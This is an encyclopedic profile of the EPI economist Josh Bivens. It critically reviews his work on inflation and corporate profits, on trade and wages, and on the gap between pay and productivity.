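# Josh Bivens: his career and his work on trade, pay, automation and AI

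## Career from the New School to chief economist, and testimony to Congress

Josh Bivens is an American macroeconomist and the chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank with close ties to the labor movement. He has worked there since 2002 and writes about trade, pay, recessions, public investment and, in recent years, automation and AI. In most of this work, he argues that policy choices and employers' power, more than technology, explain why pay has grown slowly for most American workers.

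Productivity is the average output or income produced per hour of work. Median compensation is the hourly wages and benefits of the worker in the middle of the pay distribution. Productivity and typical pay rose roughly together for three decades after the Second World War. The pay-productivity gap is the difference in their growth since 1979. Employer power is employers' ability to set pay below what it would be under full competition for workers. Aggregate demand is total spending by households, businesses and governments, while potential output is what the economy could produce if nearly everyone who wanted work had it. People lose jobs when demand falls short of potential output, and most economists expect prices to rise faster when demand exceeds it.

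### The Economic Policy Institute

Six people founded EPI in 1986: the economists Lester Thurow and Barry Bluestone, the policy writers Robert Reich and Robert Kuttner, the former Labor Secretary Ray Marshall, and Jeff Faux, who became its first president. The fullest account is *The workers’ think tank* (2024), a friendly history by the journalist Harold Meyerson that EPI published. Unions were losing members at the time and cutting their research departments. At a dinner, Faux told union presidents that the conservative Heritage Foundation had handed Ronald Reagan an 800-page plan while the Democrats had nothing, and each of them pledged three years of support. The founders were institutionalists, economists who look at how law, unions and corporate power shape prices and wages. According to Meyerson, the unions accepted from the start that EPI would publish results its funders disliked.

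Labor unions supplied about 27 percent of the funding for the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in 2010 through 2014 and 12 percent in 2024, according to its *Describing EPI*, while the share from foundations rose from about 57 to 78 percent. Unions still rank among the large donors. For 2021, EPI lists the two big teachers' unions at $200,000 or more each, with the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the Teamsters and the United Auto Workers one tier below. Several steelmakers, including US Steel and Nucor, gave much smaller sums. Steel companies and industrial unions have a direct stake in trade policy, so their donations are relevant when reading EPI's work on imports.

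News organizations usually describe EPI as left-leaning. EPI calls itself nonpartisan, but *Economic Policy Institute*, an entry on the civics education site Annenberg Classroom, treats that word as a description of EPI's tax status, because the presidents of several large unions that regularly back Democrats sit on its board.

### Education and posts

Bivens earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Maryland at College Park and a doctorate in economics at the New School for Social Research in New York. He was then an assistant professor of economics at Roosevelt University, according to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI)'s *Josh Bivens*, before moving to EPI in September 2002.

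The New School gives more room to economics outside the mainstream than most American departments do. The New School for Social Research's *Economics Recent Dissertation Titles* lists studies of older workers' bargaining power, power in global supply chains, and student loans from a post-Keynesian perspective, which gives demand a lasting influence on growth. In a profile by The New School for Social Research, one graduate recalled a labor economics course built partly around monopsony, in which one buyer has substantial control over a market. Employers can have this kind of power as buyers of labor. The listed theses date from 2016 onward, long after Bivens had left for Washington, so they are evidence about the department but not about what he learned there.

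In his first ten years at EPI, Bivens wrote a book on trade, *Everybody Wins, Except for Most of Us* (2008), and one on the Great Recession, *Failure by Design* (2011). EPI then made him research and policy director, probably in 2012. Its announcement is undated but lists the twelfth edition of *The State of Working America*, EPI's long-running data book, as due that August. The date he became chief economist is less clear. The American Prospect's author note, which appears with his articles on the coronavirus crisis, lists him only as director of research. By June 2023 he was both chief economist and research director, and by late 2024 his EPI biography gave only the title of chief economist.

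An economist in this job writes reports for people who make or argue about policy. Staff at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) also brief officials, supply numbers to allied groups in the states, talk to reporters and testify before legislatures. EPI sends work to internal and external reviewers before publication, but its authors have the final say and decide whether to respond to a reviewer. Reviewers can improve a report but not block it, whereas an editor at an academic journal can refuse a paper that fails review.

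When Bivens became director, he said in the Economic Policy Institute's announcement that rival institutions had more money and wider reach, and that EPI's main advantage was the confidence it had earned for "getting it right every time." The institute had some grounds for this claim. In 1988 its first research director, Lawrence Mishel, argued that the Commerce Department was mismeasuring manufacturing output. Mishel told Meyerson that the department suspended the data series within months and committed to revising it.

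### The inflation hearing of June 2023

Before he became director, Bivens testified to Congress on fiscal policy, monetary policy, green jobs and the effect of environmental rules on employment. On June 7, 2023, he appeared at short notice as the Democrats' witness before the House Committee on Small Business. The committee's official record, *Prices on the Rise* (2023), lists him under his full name, Lyle J. Bivens. The hearing focused on the American Rescue Plan, the $1.9 trillion package of household payments and state aid that Congress passed in early 2021. Bivens was hardly neutral on the plan; Meyerson credits him with leading its advocates.

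Gordon Gray of the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argued the opposing case before the House Committee on Small Business. He said inflation had nearly doubled within two months of the law's passage and then doubled again. American inflation was also higher than other countries' after the law passed. Gray acknowledged that no single policy was responsible. When a Republican member asked how high inflation would have been without the spending, he declined to give a number and said he had not done a backward-looking analysis.

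Gray's position is a form of the overheating account, in which government spending pushes aggregate demand above potential output and prices rise. In *Testimony prepared for the House Committee on Small Business*, Bivens (2023) argued that the data did not fit this account. Output in 2023 was almost exactly what forecasters had projected before the pandemic, and they had not projected a burst of inflation. A hot labor market normally raises workers' share of corporate income because employers compete for staff, but that share fell sharply and stayed down. Inflation outside food and energy also accelerated in every advanced economy, including those that spent little on stimulus. Across countries, he found no correlation between how far unemployment fell and how much inflation accelerated.

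The comparison with forecasts is the weakest part of this argument. An economy near the limit of its capacity cannot produce much more, so extra spending may raise prices while output stays on trend. The evidence on labor's share and on other countries is harder to explain away.

Bivens called his alternative explanation "shocks and ripples." The pandemic abruptly moved spending from services to goods and housing just as supply chains were disrupted, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised energy and food prices. In a frictionless economy, a jump in some prices would draw spending away from other goods and lower their prices, with little effect on the overall price level. Bivens argued that this adjustment takes years, and cited the economist James Tobin, who held in 1972 that uneven shortages across markets cause inflation by themselves. The ripples came as workers and firms tried to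 recover lost income, with workers asking for raises and firms protecting or widening their profit margins. Wages still rose more slowly than prices, so in his view pay growth dampened the original shock but prolonged inflation.

### Profits and prices

The best-known part of the testimony concerns corporate profits. The price of a unit of output is by definition the sum of its labor cost, nonlabor cost and profit, so any price increase can be divided exactly among the three. Bivens used the government's national accounts to do this for American corporations outside finance.

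| Component of price | Share of price growth, 2007–2019 | Share of price growth, mid-2020 to end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor costs | 58.4% | 32.8% |
| Nonlabor costs | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Profits | 13.1% | 34.4% |

Profits accounted for more than a third of the price growth, compared with about an eighth in the earlier period. The later period starts in the second quarter of 2020, at the bottom of the recession, which could exaggerate the result, but he reported that starting from the end of 2019 did not radically change it. His other measure, after-tax profit as a percentage of costs, rose from 12.9 percent at the end of 2019 to a peak of 16.7 percent in the spring of 2021, and was still 15.1 percent at the end of 2022.

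When costs rise and a firm keeps the same percentage markup, its profit per unit also rises, and the division counts that increase as profit. The one-third figure is therefore larger than the effect of wider margins alone. With costs and taxes unchanged, a move from 12.9 to 15.1 percent would raise prices by about 2 percent in all, while consumer price inflation peaked near 9 percent a year. The division also shows who received the money but not what caused prices to rise, since a surge in government-funded spending would also let sellers widen their margins. Even *Why Market Power Matters for Inflation*, from the Roosevelt Institute, another progressive think tank, says the exact relationship between markups and inflation is difficult to determine without data on individual firms.

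Market power alone does not obviously explain the inflation that began in 2021, because large corporations also had it during the preceding decades of low inflation. Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Washington Democrat, asked why some firms had been able to raise profits so much while others were struggling. Bivens told the House Committee on Small Business that part of it was luck, because firms with stock on hand during the shortages could charge what they liked. He attributed the rest to power that corporations had previously used against their own workers and small suppliers. He said that raising prices became the quickest way to increase profits in the recovery. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be tested with the national accounts. It connects his argument about inflation to his work on pay, where employer power is the main explanation.

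Economists who disagree with Bivens have mostly compared American inflation with inflation in other countries. Tyler Goodspeed argued in testimony that global factors, including corporate profit-seeking, cannot explain the initial American surge, because inflation rose so much more in the United States in 2021 than in other advanced economies. Bivens answered at the hearing that American inflation had started and peaked earlier, and that the country ranked near the middle over the whole episode.

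Both of them may be right about the years they chose. Stimulus could have enlarged the early American surge while the pandemic and the war drove the inflation that all the countries shared. Nydia Velázquez, the committee's senior Democrat, cited a Federal Reserve estimate that $5 trillion of pandemic stimulus had contributed about a third of total inflation. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim in the written testimony that inflation was not the result of policy mistakes. The claim is easier to defend as a judgment, which Bivens also offered, that a fast recovery was worth some inflation. Unemployment returned to its pre-recession rate in about two years, compared with ten in the previous recovery, and inflation-adjusted hourly pay near the bottom of the wage scale rose 9 percent between 2019 and 2022. Gray agreed that low earners had done better than in most recoveries.

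Republican members mainly questioned Bivens's experience. When asked how many years he had spent in the small business sector, he replied that his employer had fewer than 50 people. He said he had never owned a small business. Another witness, the New York vegetable farmer Dave Zittel, posed a more serious difficulty. He told the House Committee on Small Business that fertilizer and most other inputs had gone up 30 to 50 percent and that the prices he received did not cover the increase. Bivens's figures showed that the income of small business owners as a whole had grown 4.6 percent a year since the end of 2019, against 5.6 percent for all domestic income, a slightly smaller shortfall than before the pandemic. It is hard to tell from such an average how a farm like Zittel's was doing, and Bivens himself stressed how varied the sector is. For small firms caught between rising costs and large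 customers who refuse to pay more, he recommended stronger antitrust enforcement, covering how big companies treat workers and suppliers as well as what they charge consumers.

He asked for patience on interest rates. If excess demand had caused the inflation, the remedy was to cut spending or raise rates further, which would reduce employment, but if fading shocks had caused it, inflation would come down anyway. He pointed out that wage growth had already slowed sharply while unemployment was still very low, although many people had said a year earlier that this would take 6 percent unemployment. Inflation kept falling over the following year without a recession, as he had expected. But the Federal Reserve had by then raised rates at the fastest pace in decades, so the outcome fits his account without ruling out Gray's.

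## Estimates from trade models of what globalization cost American workers

Bivens's work on trade rests on conventional textbook theory. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Everybody Wins, Except for Most of Us* (2008), he argued that economists and politicians had been telling the public only half of what the textbooks teach. Trade between a rich country and much poorer ones raises national income in both. It also lowers demand in the rich country for workers without college degrees, who are most of the workforce. They can lose more in wages than they gain from cheaper goods, which leaves most workers worse off unless the winners compensate them. Bivens thought the United States had never come close to compensating them.

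### The theory behind the argument

A year earlier, in the Economic Policy Institute's *Globalization and American Wages* (2007), Bivens explained the mechanism with an imaginary economy that employs workers and professionals and makes only apparel and aircraft. Apparel uses twice as many workers per professional as aircraft does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose workers earn $50,000, professionals earn $100,000, and pay is the only cost. An apparel firm with $1.2 million in sales could then employ 12 workers and 6 professionals, and an aircraft firm with the same sales could employ 8 of each.

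A tariff cut now makes foreign apparel cheaper. The apparel firm closes, and an aircraft firm of the same size opens to serve growing exports. The apparel firm's 12 workers and 6 professionals lose their jobs, but the aircraft firm needs 8 of each. Four workers cannot find jobs at the old wage, while the aircraft firm is two professionals short. Workers' pay falls and professionals' pay rises until it is worthwhile for employers to use more workers per professional. Employers can replace anyone who refuses the lower wage, so pay also falls for workers outside the apparel industry.

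Economists know this result as the Stolper-Samuelson theorem, after a 1941 paper by Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson. The Princeton economist Paul Krugman (2008), in *Trade and Wages, Reconsidered*, wrote the relation between prices and wages in one line:

P̂(X) − P̂(Y) = (θ(X) − θ(Y)) × (ŵ(S) − ŵ(U))

The hats stand for percentage changes. X is the skill-intensive good, here aircraft, and Y is apparel. P is a price, θ is the share of skilled labor in a good's cost, and w(S) and w(U) are the wages of skilled and unskilled labor. In the invented example, professionals' pay makes up two-thirds of the cost of aircraft and half the cost of apparel, a difference of one-sixth. If aircraft prices don't change, a 1 percent fall in the price of apparel therefore shifts relative wages by 6 percent, with professionals gaining 2 percent and workers losing 4 percent. Cheaper clothes cannot make up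 for the workers' loss, because even a worker who bought only clothes would save just 1 percent.

The theorem holds only if the country keeps making both goods and people can move freely between industries. Moving takes time, and Krugman advised against applying the theorem to periods as short as five years. The theorem predicts losses for whichever kind of labor is scarcer in the country than in the rest of the world. In the United States, that is workers without degrees, who are a majority of the workforce but a smaller share of it than in the world as a whole.

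### National income and welfare

Bivens objected to the many defenses of trade that point only to the rise in national income. He argued that national income counts dollars regardless of who receives them, so its growth does not establish that the country is better off. By the Pareto principle, economists can call a change an improvement without making a value judgment only if it helps someone and harms nobody. Trade fails this test because it harms some people, but it passes a weaker one, under which the winners need only be able to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Bivens replied that the possibility of compensation does not help workers who never receive it. He also thought economists applied the weaker test selectively. He guessed that most of them would oppose tax cuts financed by across-the-board spending cuts, although textbook reasoning suggests that these would also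 raise national income.

He is right about the logic, but it does not show that trade has lowered welfare either. Whether it has depends on how much weight one gives each group, including workers abroad. Krugman considered the development of very poor countries a reason to keep trade open even if it lowers some American wages. Bivens took the concern seriously but argued that poor countries already gave up a lot for access to American customers, because trade treaties restricted what policies their governments could adopt.

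### Turning trade flows into dollars

To estimate the losses, Bivens used a computable general equilibrium model that Krugman had published in 1995. This kind of model is a set of equations that economists solve for all the prices and wages in an economy at once. Some have hundreds of equations, but Krugman's is small enough that he called the results "glorified back of the envelope estimates." The model estimates what American wages would be if the country could not trade manufactured goods with poorer countries. The more of this trade there is, the further prices and wages would have to move to eliminate it, and the larger the estimated effect on pay.

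*Using standard models to benchmark the costs of globalization for American workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2013) gives the clearest version of the calculation. Bivens measured trade with less-developed countries as the average of imports and exports, which was 6.4 percent of GDP in 2011. According to the model, trade on this scale widened the pay gap between college graduates and other workers by 10.0 percent. Using proportions from his 2008 results, he divided this into a 4.5 percent gain for graduates and a 5.5 percent loss for everyone else. The loss extends to workers whose jobs can't be replaced by imports, such as waitresses, because former apparel workers compete for those jobs.

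Workers without a four-year degree earned an average of $16.14 an hour, or about $32,300 for 2,000 hours. A 5.5 percent loss of that pay is close to the $1,761 that Bivens reported and rounded to $1,800. He attributed $564 of the loss, roughly a third, to China, in line with its share of the trade. He therefore assumed that a dollar of trade with China affects wages as much as a dollar of trade with any other poor country.

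Bivens described the $1,761 as the cost of growing trade, but he based it on the effect of all trade with poorer countries in 2011, including trade that already existed in 1979. The model's estimate of that effect rose from 2.7 percent in 1979 to 10.0 percent in 2011, an increase of 7.3 points. Dividing that increase in the same proportions gives a loss of about 4 percent, or $1,300 a year.

| Publication | Year of estimate | Loss per full-time worker | Loss per two-earner household | Wage used |
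|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 briefing paper | 2006 | – | More than $2,000 | Median |
| 2008 book | 2006 | About $1,400 | More than $2,500 | Median |
| 2013 paper | 2011 | $1,761 | $3,084 | Average for workers without a four-year degree |

The 2013 figures are higher partly because trade with poorer countries had grown and prices had risen by about a tenth, but they also describe a different worker. The household figures are less than double the individual ones because the two earners together work fewer hours than two full-time employees. In 2013, Bivens assumed a combined 3,500 hours a year. The 2007 and 2008 household figures are both for 2006, so the difference between them must come from a change in the method or in the household he had in mind, rather than from inflation or trade growth.

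Bivens compared these losses with costs that policymakers already took seriously. In 2011 the same full-time worker paid about $775 in federal income tax, and closing Social Security's 75-year funding gap through payroll taxes would have cost $862. He also calculated that trade with poorer countries explained a third of the growth in the college pay gap since 1979 and 93 percent of its growth since 1995. The second share is so high because the gap widened by only 4.8 points after 1995, so even a modest trade effect accounts for nearly all of the increase. Other forces may have had large effects that offset each other.

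### Krugman's doubts about the use of his model

Estimates from the 1990s had been small. Krugman's 1995 model implied that trade with developing countries had raised the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled workers by about 3 percent. Robert Lawrence, another trade economist, reached the same figure, and other studies' estimates ranged from 1.4 to 7 percent. But Equitable Growth's *Globalization*, a post responding to a later Krugman paper, argues that trade put no downward pressure on less-skilled workers' pay through this channel up to the mid-1990s.

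Imports from developing countries then roughly doubled as a share of the economy, and Bivens scaled up the estimate. Krugman agreed that trade was probably increasing inequality, but wrote that Bivens's type of calculation "may exaggerate" the effect. The problem is that it assumes the effect grows in proportion to trade. In the 2013 figures, each additional 1 percent of GDP in trade widens the pay gap by about 1.5 percent in both 1979 and 2011.

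Much of the growth in imports was in electronics, which China assembled from parts made elsewhere, so it is less reasonable to assume that wage losses grow in proportion to imports than it would be if the United States still imported mostly clothing and shoes. Imported inputs made up 57 percent of the value of Chinese computer exports in 2002, and assembly and testing came to less than 3 percent of the input cost of an iPod. When an American buys a Chinese computer full of Japanese components, most of the money pays for skilled work in a rich country. In a numerical example by Krugman, rich countries move only the assembly stage abroad. Imports rise from 13.6 to 53.5 percent of the rich country's GDP, but the wage loss for unskilled workers grows only from 11.8 to 13.6 percent. He chose the numbers for illustration, so they can't be used to correct Bivens's estimate, but they show how far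 off a proportional calculation could be.

Lawrence went further and concluded that the new imports had not contributed to rising inequality. They seemed too sophisticated to compete with low-skilled American labor, and the United States had largely stopped making the goods that poor countries make. Data from EPI's own *State of Working America* gave him some support. Workers without degrees made up 79 percent of those displaced by trade between 2000 and 2004, down from 88 percent in the 1980s and only slightly more than their 74 percent share of American jobs in 2000. Krugman thought Lawrence had dismissed the problem too quickly, because industry statistics lump simple assembly together with chip design. He concluded that nobody could measure the true effect with the data available.

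Bivens kept the proportional method in 2013. The 5.5 percent figure is probably too high for the channel it covers. He has argued that the total effect is larger because the model leaves out the "threat effect", in which employers can hold down wages just by credibly threatening to move production abroad. Some studies support this account of employer power, including one that Bivens published in 2006 on how imports reduce the share of industry profits that workers receive. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of the threat effect, so it is hard to say whether it offsets the overstatement.

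### Local or national losses

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American communities that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports, and found that the damage was greatest where the exposed factories were. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Adding insult to injury* (2017), Bivens used their results to check his own. By his reading, each $1,000 of imports per worker lowered wages by about 0.7 percent. Imports from all low-wage countries came to roughly $8,000 per worker in 2016, which implies a wage loss of 5.6 percent, almost exactly his earlier figure.

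The match is weaker evidence than it appears. Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured differences between places, which do not show how much wages fell everywhere. Bivens also applied their estimate to all imports, which assumes it holds all the way down to zero trade.

The two approaches also make opposite assumptions about whether people move. In *Getting straight about the costs of trade*, Bernstein (2016) explained the difference with an example of two towns. One has a factory and a restaurant, and the other has only a restaurant. When imports hurt the factory, its workers compete for restaurant jobs in their own town and eat out less. In Bivens's model, some of them also look for work in the other town and push down wages there. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that most displaced workers stayed where they were, so the second restaurant's staff would be largely unaffected.

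Bivens replied that exposure to imports was widespread. Areas near the top of the range had about twice the exposure of the typical area, and areas near the bottom had half. He calculated that typical workers lost about $4,000 a year in the most exposed areas and $1,000 in the least exposed. This is a fair objection to the idea that trade harmed only a few factory towns, although the dollar amounts depend on the same extrapolation. He added that slow adjustment was not reassuring, because wages elsewhere would fall further as displaced workers spread out. If those workers never spread out, the model is wrong to assume a single national wage, and the losses are larger and concentrated in fewer places.

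### Compensation and trade agreements

The main federal program for workers harmed by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, spent $655 million on income support and $200 million on training in 2006. If 70 million workers each lost $1,400, the total would be nearly $100 billion a year. Bivens also objected that retraining and temporary benefits help people who lose a job to imports, while most of the loss he estimated is a permanent reduction in the pay of people who kept theirs. He called for universal health care, secure pensions, public investment in education, and redistribution where these were not enough. In 2007 he also warned that the offshoring of service work could lower the pay of workers without degrees by about another 9 percent over the next 10 to 20 years, a figure that came from using other economists' forecasts in the same model.

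Fully compensating the people who lose from trade would be politically difficult. In the 2017 report, Bivens used a rule of thumb that trade redistributes five or six times as much income as it creates, so the winners would have to give up about 80 percent of their gains to cover the losers' losses.

His view of trade treaties changed somewhat over the same period. In the book he wrote that the main threat to American living standards came from "the very fact of this integration, not its terms." He thought labor standards in treaties were worth having but expected them to protect American pay only slightly. By 2017 he argued that policy had made the damage much worse. The government, he said, had let the dollar stay too high for balanced trade, which made exports expensive and cost factory jobs. He argued that treaties had also given corporations new protections, such as the right to bring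 claims against foreign governments before special tribunals, and that these protections made it safer to build factories abroad and weakened American workers in wage negotiations. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, which represents manufacturers and the United Steelworkers union, supported the research.

The two positions are compatible, because policy can add to a loss that would have happened anyway. But Bivens gave no separate estimate of what the treaties added. He also dismissed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed Pacific trade agreement, partly because forecasters expected it to raise GDP by no more than 0.4 percent after ten years. An agreement that affected trade so little would probably also do little harm to wages through trade, so his case against it depends mostly on bargaining power and corporate protections. He concluded that the United States should stop negotiating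 broad trade agreements.

### Tariffs in 2025 and 2026

Bivens opposed the broad tariffs that the Trump administration introduced in 2025. In *Tariffs*, Hersh and Bivens (2025) argued that they would reduce exports along with imports and leave the trade deficit mostly unchanged, because American exporters use imported parts, other countries retaliate, and tariffs tend to raise the value of the dollar. They supported narrow tariffs as part of a plan for particular industries. Their main example was steel and aluminum, where foreign government subsidies had caused chronic oversupply.

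In April 2025 the White House cited a post by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) as evidence that tariffs had not caused inflation. In EPI's *Trump administration misleadingly cites EPI in tariffs announcement*, Bivens and Adam Hersh replied that the post had examined tariffs on about $50 billion of steel and aluminum, less than 2 percent of the imports affected by the new tariffs.

They addressed wages directly the following month, in the Economic Policy Institute's *The U.S. approach to globalization has gone from bad to worse*. Tariffs might eventually raise the pay of workers without degrees, they wrote, but graduates and business owners would lose more than those workers gained. They would have accepted this if there were no other way to raise pay, but they preferred stronger unions, a higher minimum wage and full employment, because they attributed at least three-quarters of the lag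 between these workers' pay and productivity to causes other than trade. They also proposed tariffs of 5, 10 or 15 percent on countries that violate labor rights, with no tariff for countries with the best records and a ban on imports from those with the worst. For comparison, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) put the average American tariff at 9.6 percent in December 2025.

The Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026, that most of the 2025 tariff increases had no valid legal basis. In April, Bivens (2026) pointed out in *Supporting manufacturing employment* that factories employed 157,000 fewer people on average in 2025 than in 2024. This shows that the tariffs did not produce a manufacturing boom, but it does not show that they caused the decline. In a 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Azzimonti and Titcomb found that the tariffs had no large effect on the labor market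 in either direction.

Bivens himself proposed helping manufacturing by weakening the dollar. He suggested that the U.S. government buy foreign assets when other governments buy American ones to hold down their currencies, and that it raise taxes to shrink the budget deficit and lower interest rates. He also wanted to hasten the end of what he called an AI-driven stock market bubble, which attracts foreign money and pushes up the dollar. By his very rough estimate, closing the trade deficit in manufactured goods would bring back close to 3 million jobs, about a quarter of current factory employment. He acknowledged that even this would not reverse the long decline in manufacturing's share of all jobs.

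## Evidence from recession and pay data, and the work with Lawrence Mishel

Bivens estimates that trade explains no more than a quarter of the gap between pay and productivity. He studied the other causes mostly with Lawrence Mishel, a labor economist who joined the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in 1987 and was its president from 2002 to 2017. They worked together on the data book *The State of Working America*, which EPI has published 12 times since 1988. Bivens has contributed to it since 2002, and he and Mishel wrote the 2012 edition with two others.

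### The Great Recession and *Failure by Design*

In *Failure by Design* (2011), Bivens used the data book's figures to explain the Great Recession. Mishel wrote only the foreword, though some booksellers list him as a co-author.

During the 2000s, a housing bubble added trillions of dollars to household wealth on paper, and families borrowed and spent more. When house prices collapsed, spending did too, leaving aggregate demand far below potential output. Unemployment rose more than in any recession since the Great Depression. The Recovery Act of 2009, a package of roughly $800 billion in tax cuts, aid and public spending, replaced some of the lost demand. Bivens credited it with the modest growth in jobs and output that followed, but he described the policy response in one heading as "Apathy, not overreach" and thought the government had done too little.

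The second half of the book covers the 30 years before the crash. Bivens argued that five policy choices had already left most families in a weak position. Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, and workers who tried to organize had less and less legal protection. Trade policy exposed ordinary workers to foreign competition while shielding elites. Finance grew at the expense of the rest of the economy, and policymakers stopped treating full employment as a goal. He wrote that this economy "was designed, specifically, to guarantee that the powerful reaped a larger share."

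A reviewer for the Jesuit weekly America praised the book and considered its long historical trends the key to it, such as the fall in the share of workers in unions from 26 percent in 1973 to 13 percent in 2009. The reviewer was less satisfied with its treatment of the Recovery Act. Christina Romer, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, and Paul Krugman had said that the package should have been much larger and aimed at the households most likely to spend the money. The reviewer thought that Bivens, who agreed that more was needed, had not quite answered them.

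The book's two halves are less dependent on each other than the title suggests. A housing collapse of that size would probably have caused a deep recession even if pay had kept up with productivity. The word "design" also implies intent, which wage data cannot establish. An unchanged minimum wage loses value whether Congress wants low wages or cannot agree on a bill.

### Measuring the pay-productivity gap

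Mishel and Jared Bernstein first drew attention to the pay-productivity gap in 1994. Bivens and Mishel set out the standard version of the calculation in the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker’s Pay* (2015). They used net productivity, which subtracts the wear on buildings and machines from output, because nobody can pay wages out of money needed to replace worn-out equipment. They then divided the gap into three parts:

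p − m = (p − c) + (c − a) + (a − m)

Here p is the growth of net productivity, adjusted for inflation with the prices of everything the economy produces. The same productivity growth adjusted with consumer prices is c. Average compensation grows at rate a and median compensation at rate m, both adjusted with consumer prices. The three parts must add up to the whole gap. Mishel updated the figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *Growing inequalities, reflecting growing employer power, have generated a productivity–pay gap* (2021):

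| Part of the gap, 1979–2019 | Percentage points a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices rose faster than output prices (p − c) | 0.19 | 19.0% |
| Labor's share of income fell (c − a) | 0.19 | 18.8% |
| Average pay rose faster than median pay (a − m) | 0.61 | 62.2% |

The price difference arises partly because output includes machinery and computers, which became cheaper relative to what households buy. About three-quarters of the rest of the gap comes from inequality among employees, and about a quarter from a shift toward profits and other income from capital. After 2000, however, the fall in labor's share of income mattered slightly more than pay inequality.

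This is awkward for a theory that stresses employer power, because a company that underpays its workers should earn higher profits, but most of the income that median workers missed went to other employees. Bivens and Mishel had addressed part of the problem in a 2013 article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, where they argued that much of the pay of executives and financial professionals is rent, meaning income beyond what it would take to get someone to do the job. Official statistics count a chief executive's salary and stock options as labor income, so a company can hold down wages and pass the savings to its executives without reducing labor's share.

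Between 1979 and 2019, annual wages rose 345 percent for the top 0.1 percent of earners and 26 percent for the bottom 90 percent, which makes this explanation plausible at the very top. It is less plausible for earners just below, because hourly pay at the 95th percentile rose 63 percent while median pay rose 15 percent, and most people at the 95th percentile do not run companies or work in finance.

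### The 2021 accounting of causes

The three-part division shows where the money went but not why. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) tried to measure the causes. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity grew 56.0 percent and median compensation grew 13.0 percent, both adjusted using consumer prices, which left a gap of 43.0 percentage points. For each cause, they took an estimate, usually from other researchers, of how much it had lowered the median wage. They then added the estimates and divided the total by 43.0.

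| Cause | Reduction in median wage | Share of the 43-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 5.5 percent | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Weaker collective bargaining | 7.9% | 18.4% |
| Globalization | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Large buyers squeezing their suppliers | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| Outsourcing of work to contractors | 2.25% | 5.2% |
| Noncompete agreements, which bar workers from joining rivals | 2.25% | 5.2% |
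| Treating employees as independent contractors | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Fewer salaried workers with overtime rights | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Total | 32.7% | 76.0% |

The first three causes account for 55 percent of the gap and the other five for just over 20 percent. Mishel and Bivens attributed none of the gap after 1995 to automation. They also listed causes they could not measure, such as wage theft and forced arbitration. An article based on the same work, *The Productivity-Median Compensation Gap in the United States*, appeared in the International Productivity Monitor that fall.

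The dollar figures contain an arithmetic error. Median compensation rose from $20.48 an hour in 1979 to $23.15 in 2017, and Mishel and Bivens wrote that it would have reached $33.10 if it had grown as fast as productivity. But productivity grew 56.0 percent, which would have raised pay only to $31.95. They seem to have added 43 percent to the 2017 wage, although the 43-point gap between productivity and pay growth is a percentage of the 1979 wage. The true shortfall was $8.80 an hour, not $9.95. The Economic Policy Institute repeated the error in the headline of a press release, *Workers would be earning $10 more per hour*. Mishel's update four months later started from the 1979 wage and put the loss by 2019 at $9.00.

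The same error makes the explained share too small. Mishel and Bivens used the 2017 wage to convert the causes' effects into dollars, so the three main causes cost the median worker about $5.44 an hour and all eight cost $7.57. Those amounts are 62 percent and 86 percent of a shortfall of $8.80.

### Whether the causes can be added together

Adding the estimates is valid only if each one leaves out the effects of the others. Some clearly overlap. Imports closed unionized factories, so trade caused part of the damage attributed to weaker unions. Mishel and Bivens cited other EPI research which found that automation and globalization together explain less than a fifth of the decline in private-sector bargaining. If so, the overlap between trade and unions is at most about 1.6 of the 7.9 points. They gave no similar figure for unemployment, which also weakens unions. They acknowledged some double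 counting between outsourcing and the power of large buyers, but expected the causes they had left out to make up for it. They also argued that the causes reinforce each other, since a noncompete agreement does more harm to a worker who already has few other job options. That is plausible, but they did not estimate the size of the effect.

The estimates also cover different groups. The union figure covers all workers, while the trade figure covers only those without a four-year degree. The trade figure includes trade that already existed in 1979, and would be about 4 percent without it. The figure for large buyers comes from average earnings at publicly owned companies outside finance. For outsourcing, Mishel and Bivens assumed that 15 percent of jobs had moved to contractors that pay 15 percent less, and multiplied the two numbers. They called this estimate speculative.

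The total for the eight causes depends most on what counts as excess unemployment. Unemployment averaged 6.3 percent over the period, and Mishel and Bivens estimated how much faster wages would have grown if it had averaged 5.5 percent. With a target of 5 percent, they put the loss at 18.3 percent of the median wage instead of 10.0 percent. The eight causes would then add up to about $9.50 an hour, which is more than the entire shortfall and leaves no room for wage theft or the other causes they did not measure. A lower target might also have produced more inflation, which would have reduced workers' gain in purchasing power.

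The 2021 work is good evidence that these policies together had a large effect, but it can't support a figure as exact as 76 percent. Bivens and Shierholz, now EPI's president, have since given higher shares for two of the causes. In *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), published by the AFT, one of the teachers' unions that fund EPI, they attributed nearly a third of the gap to unemployment and a quarter to the decline of unions. They cited the 2021 paper for the union share, but its figures give 18 percent, or 21 percent with the arithmetic corrected.

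The case is stronger for low-wage workers. Pay at the 10th percentile fell 2.1 percent between 1979 and 2017, and Mishel and Bivens estimated that the declining value of the minimum wage had lowered their pay by 16.7 percent. The timing also fits, since the gap between low and median wages grew only between 1979 and 1987, when inflation was eroding the minimum wage most rapidly. Mishel and Bivens assumed that the minimum wage had no effect on median pay.

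### Economists who find a smaller gap

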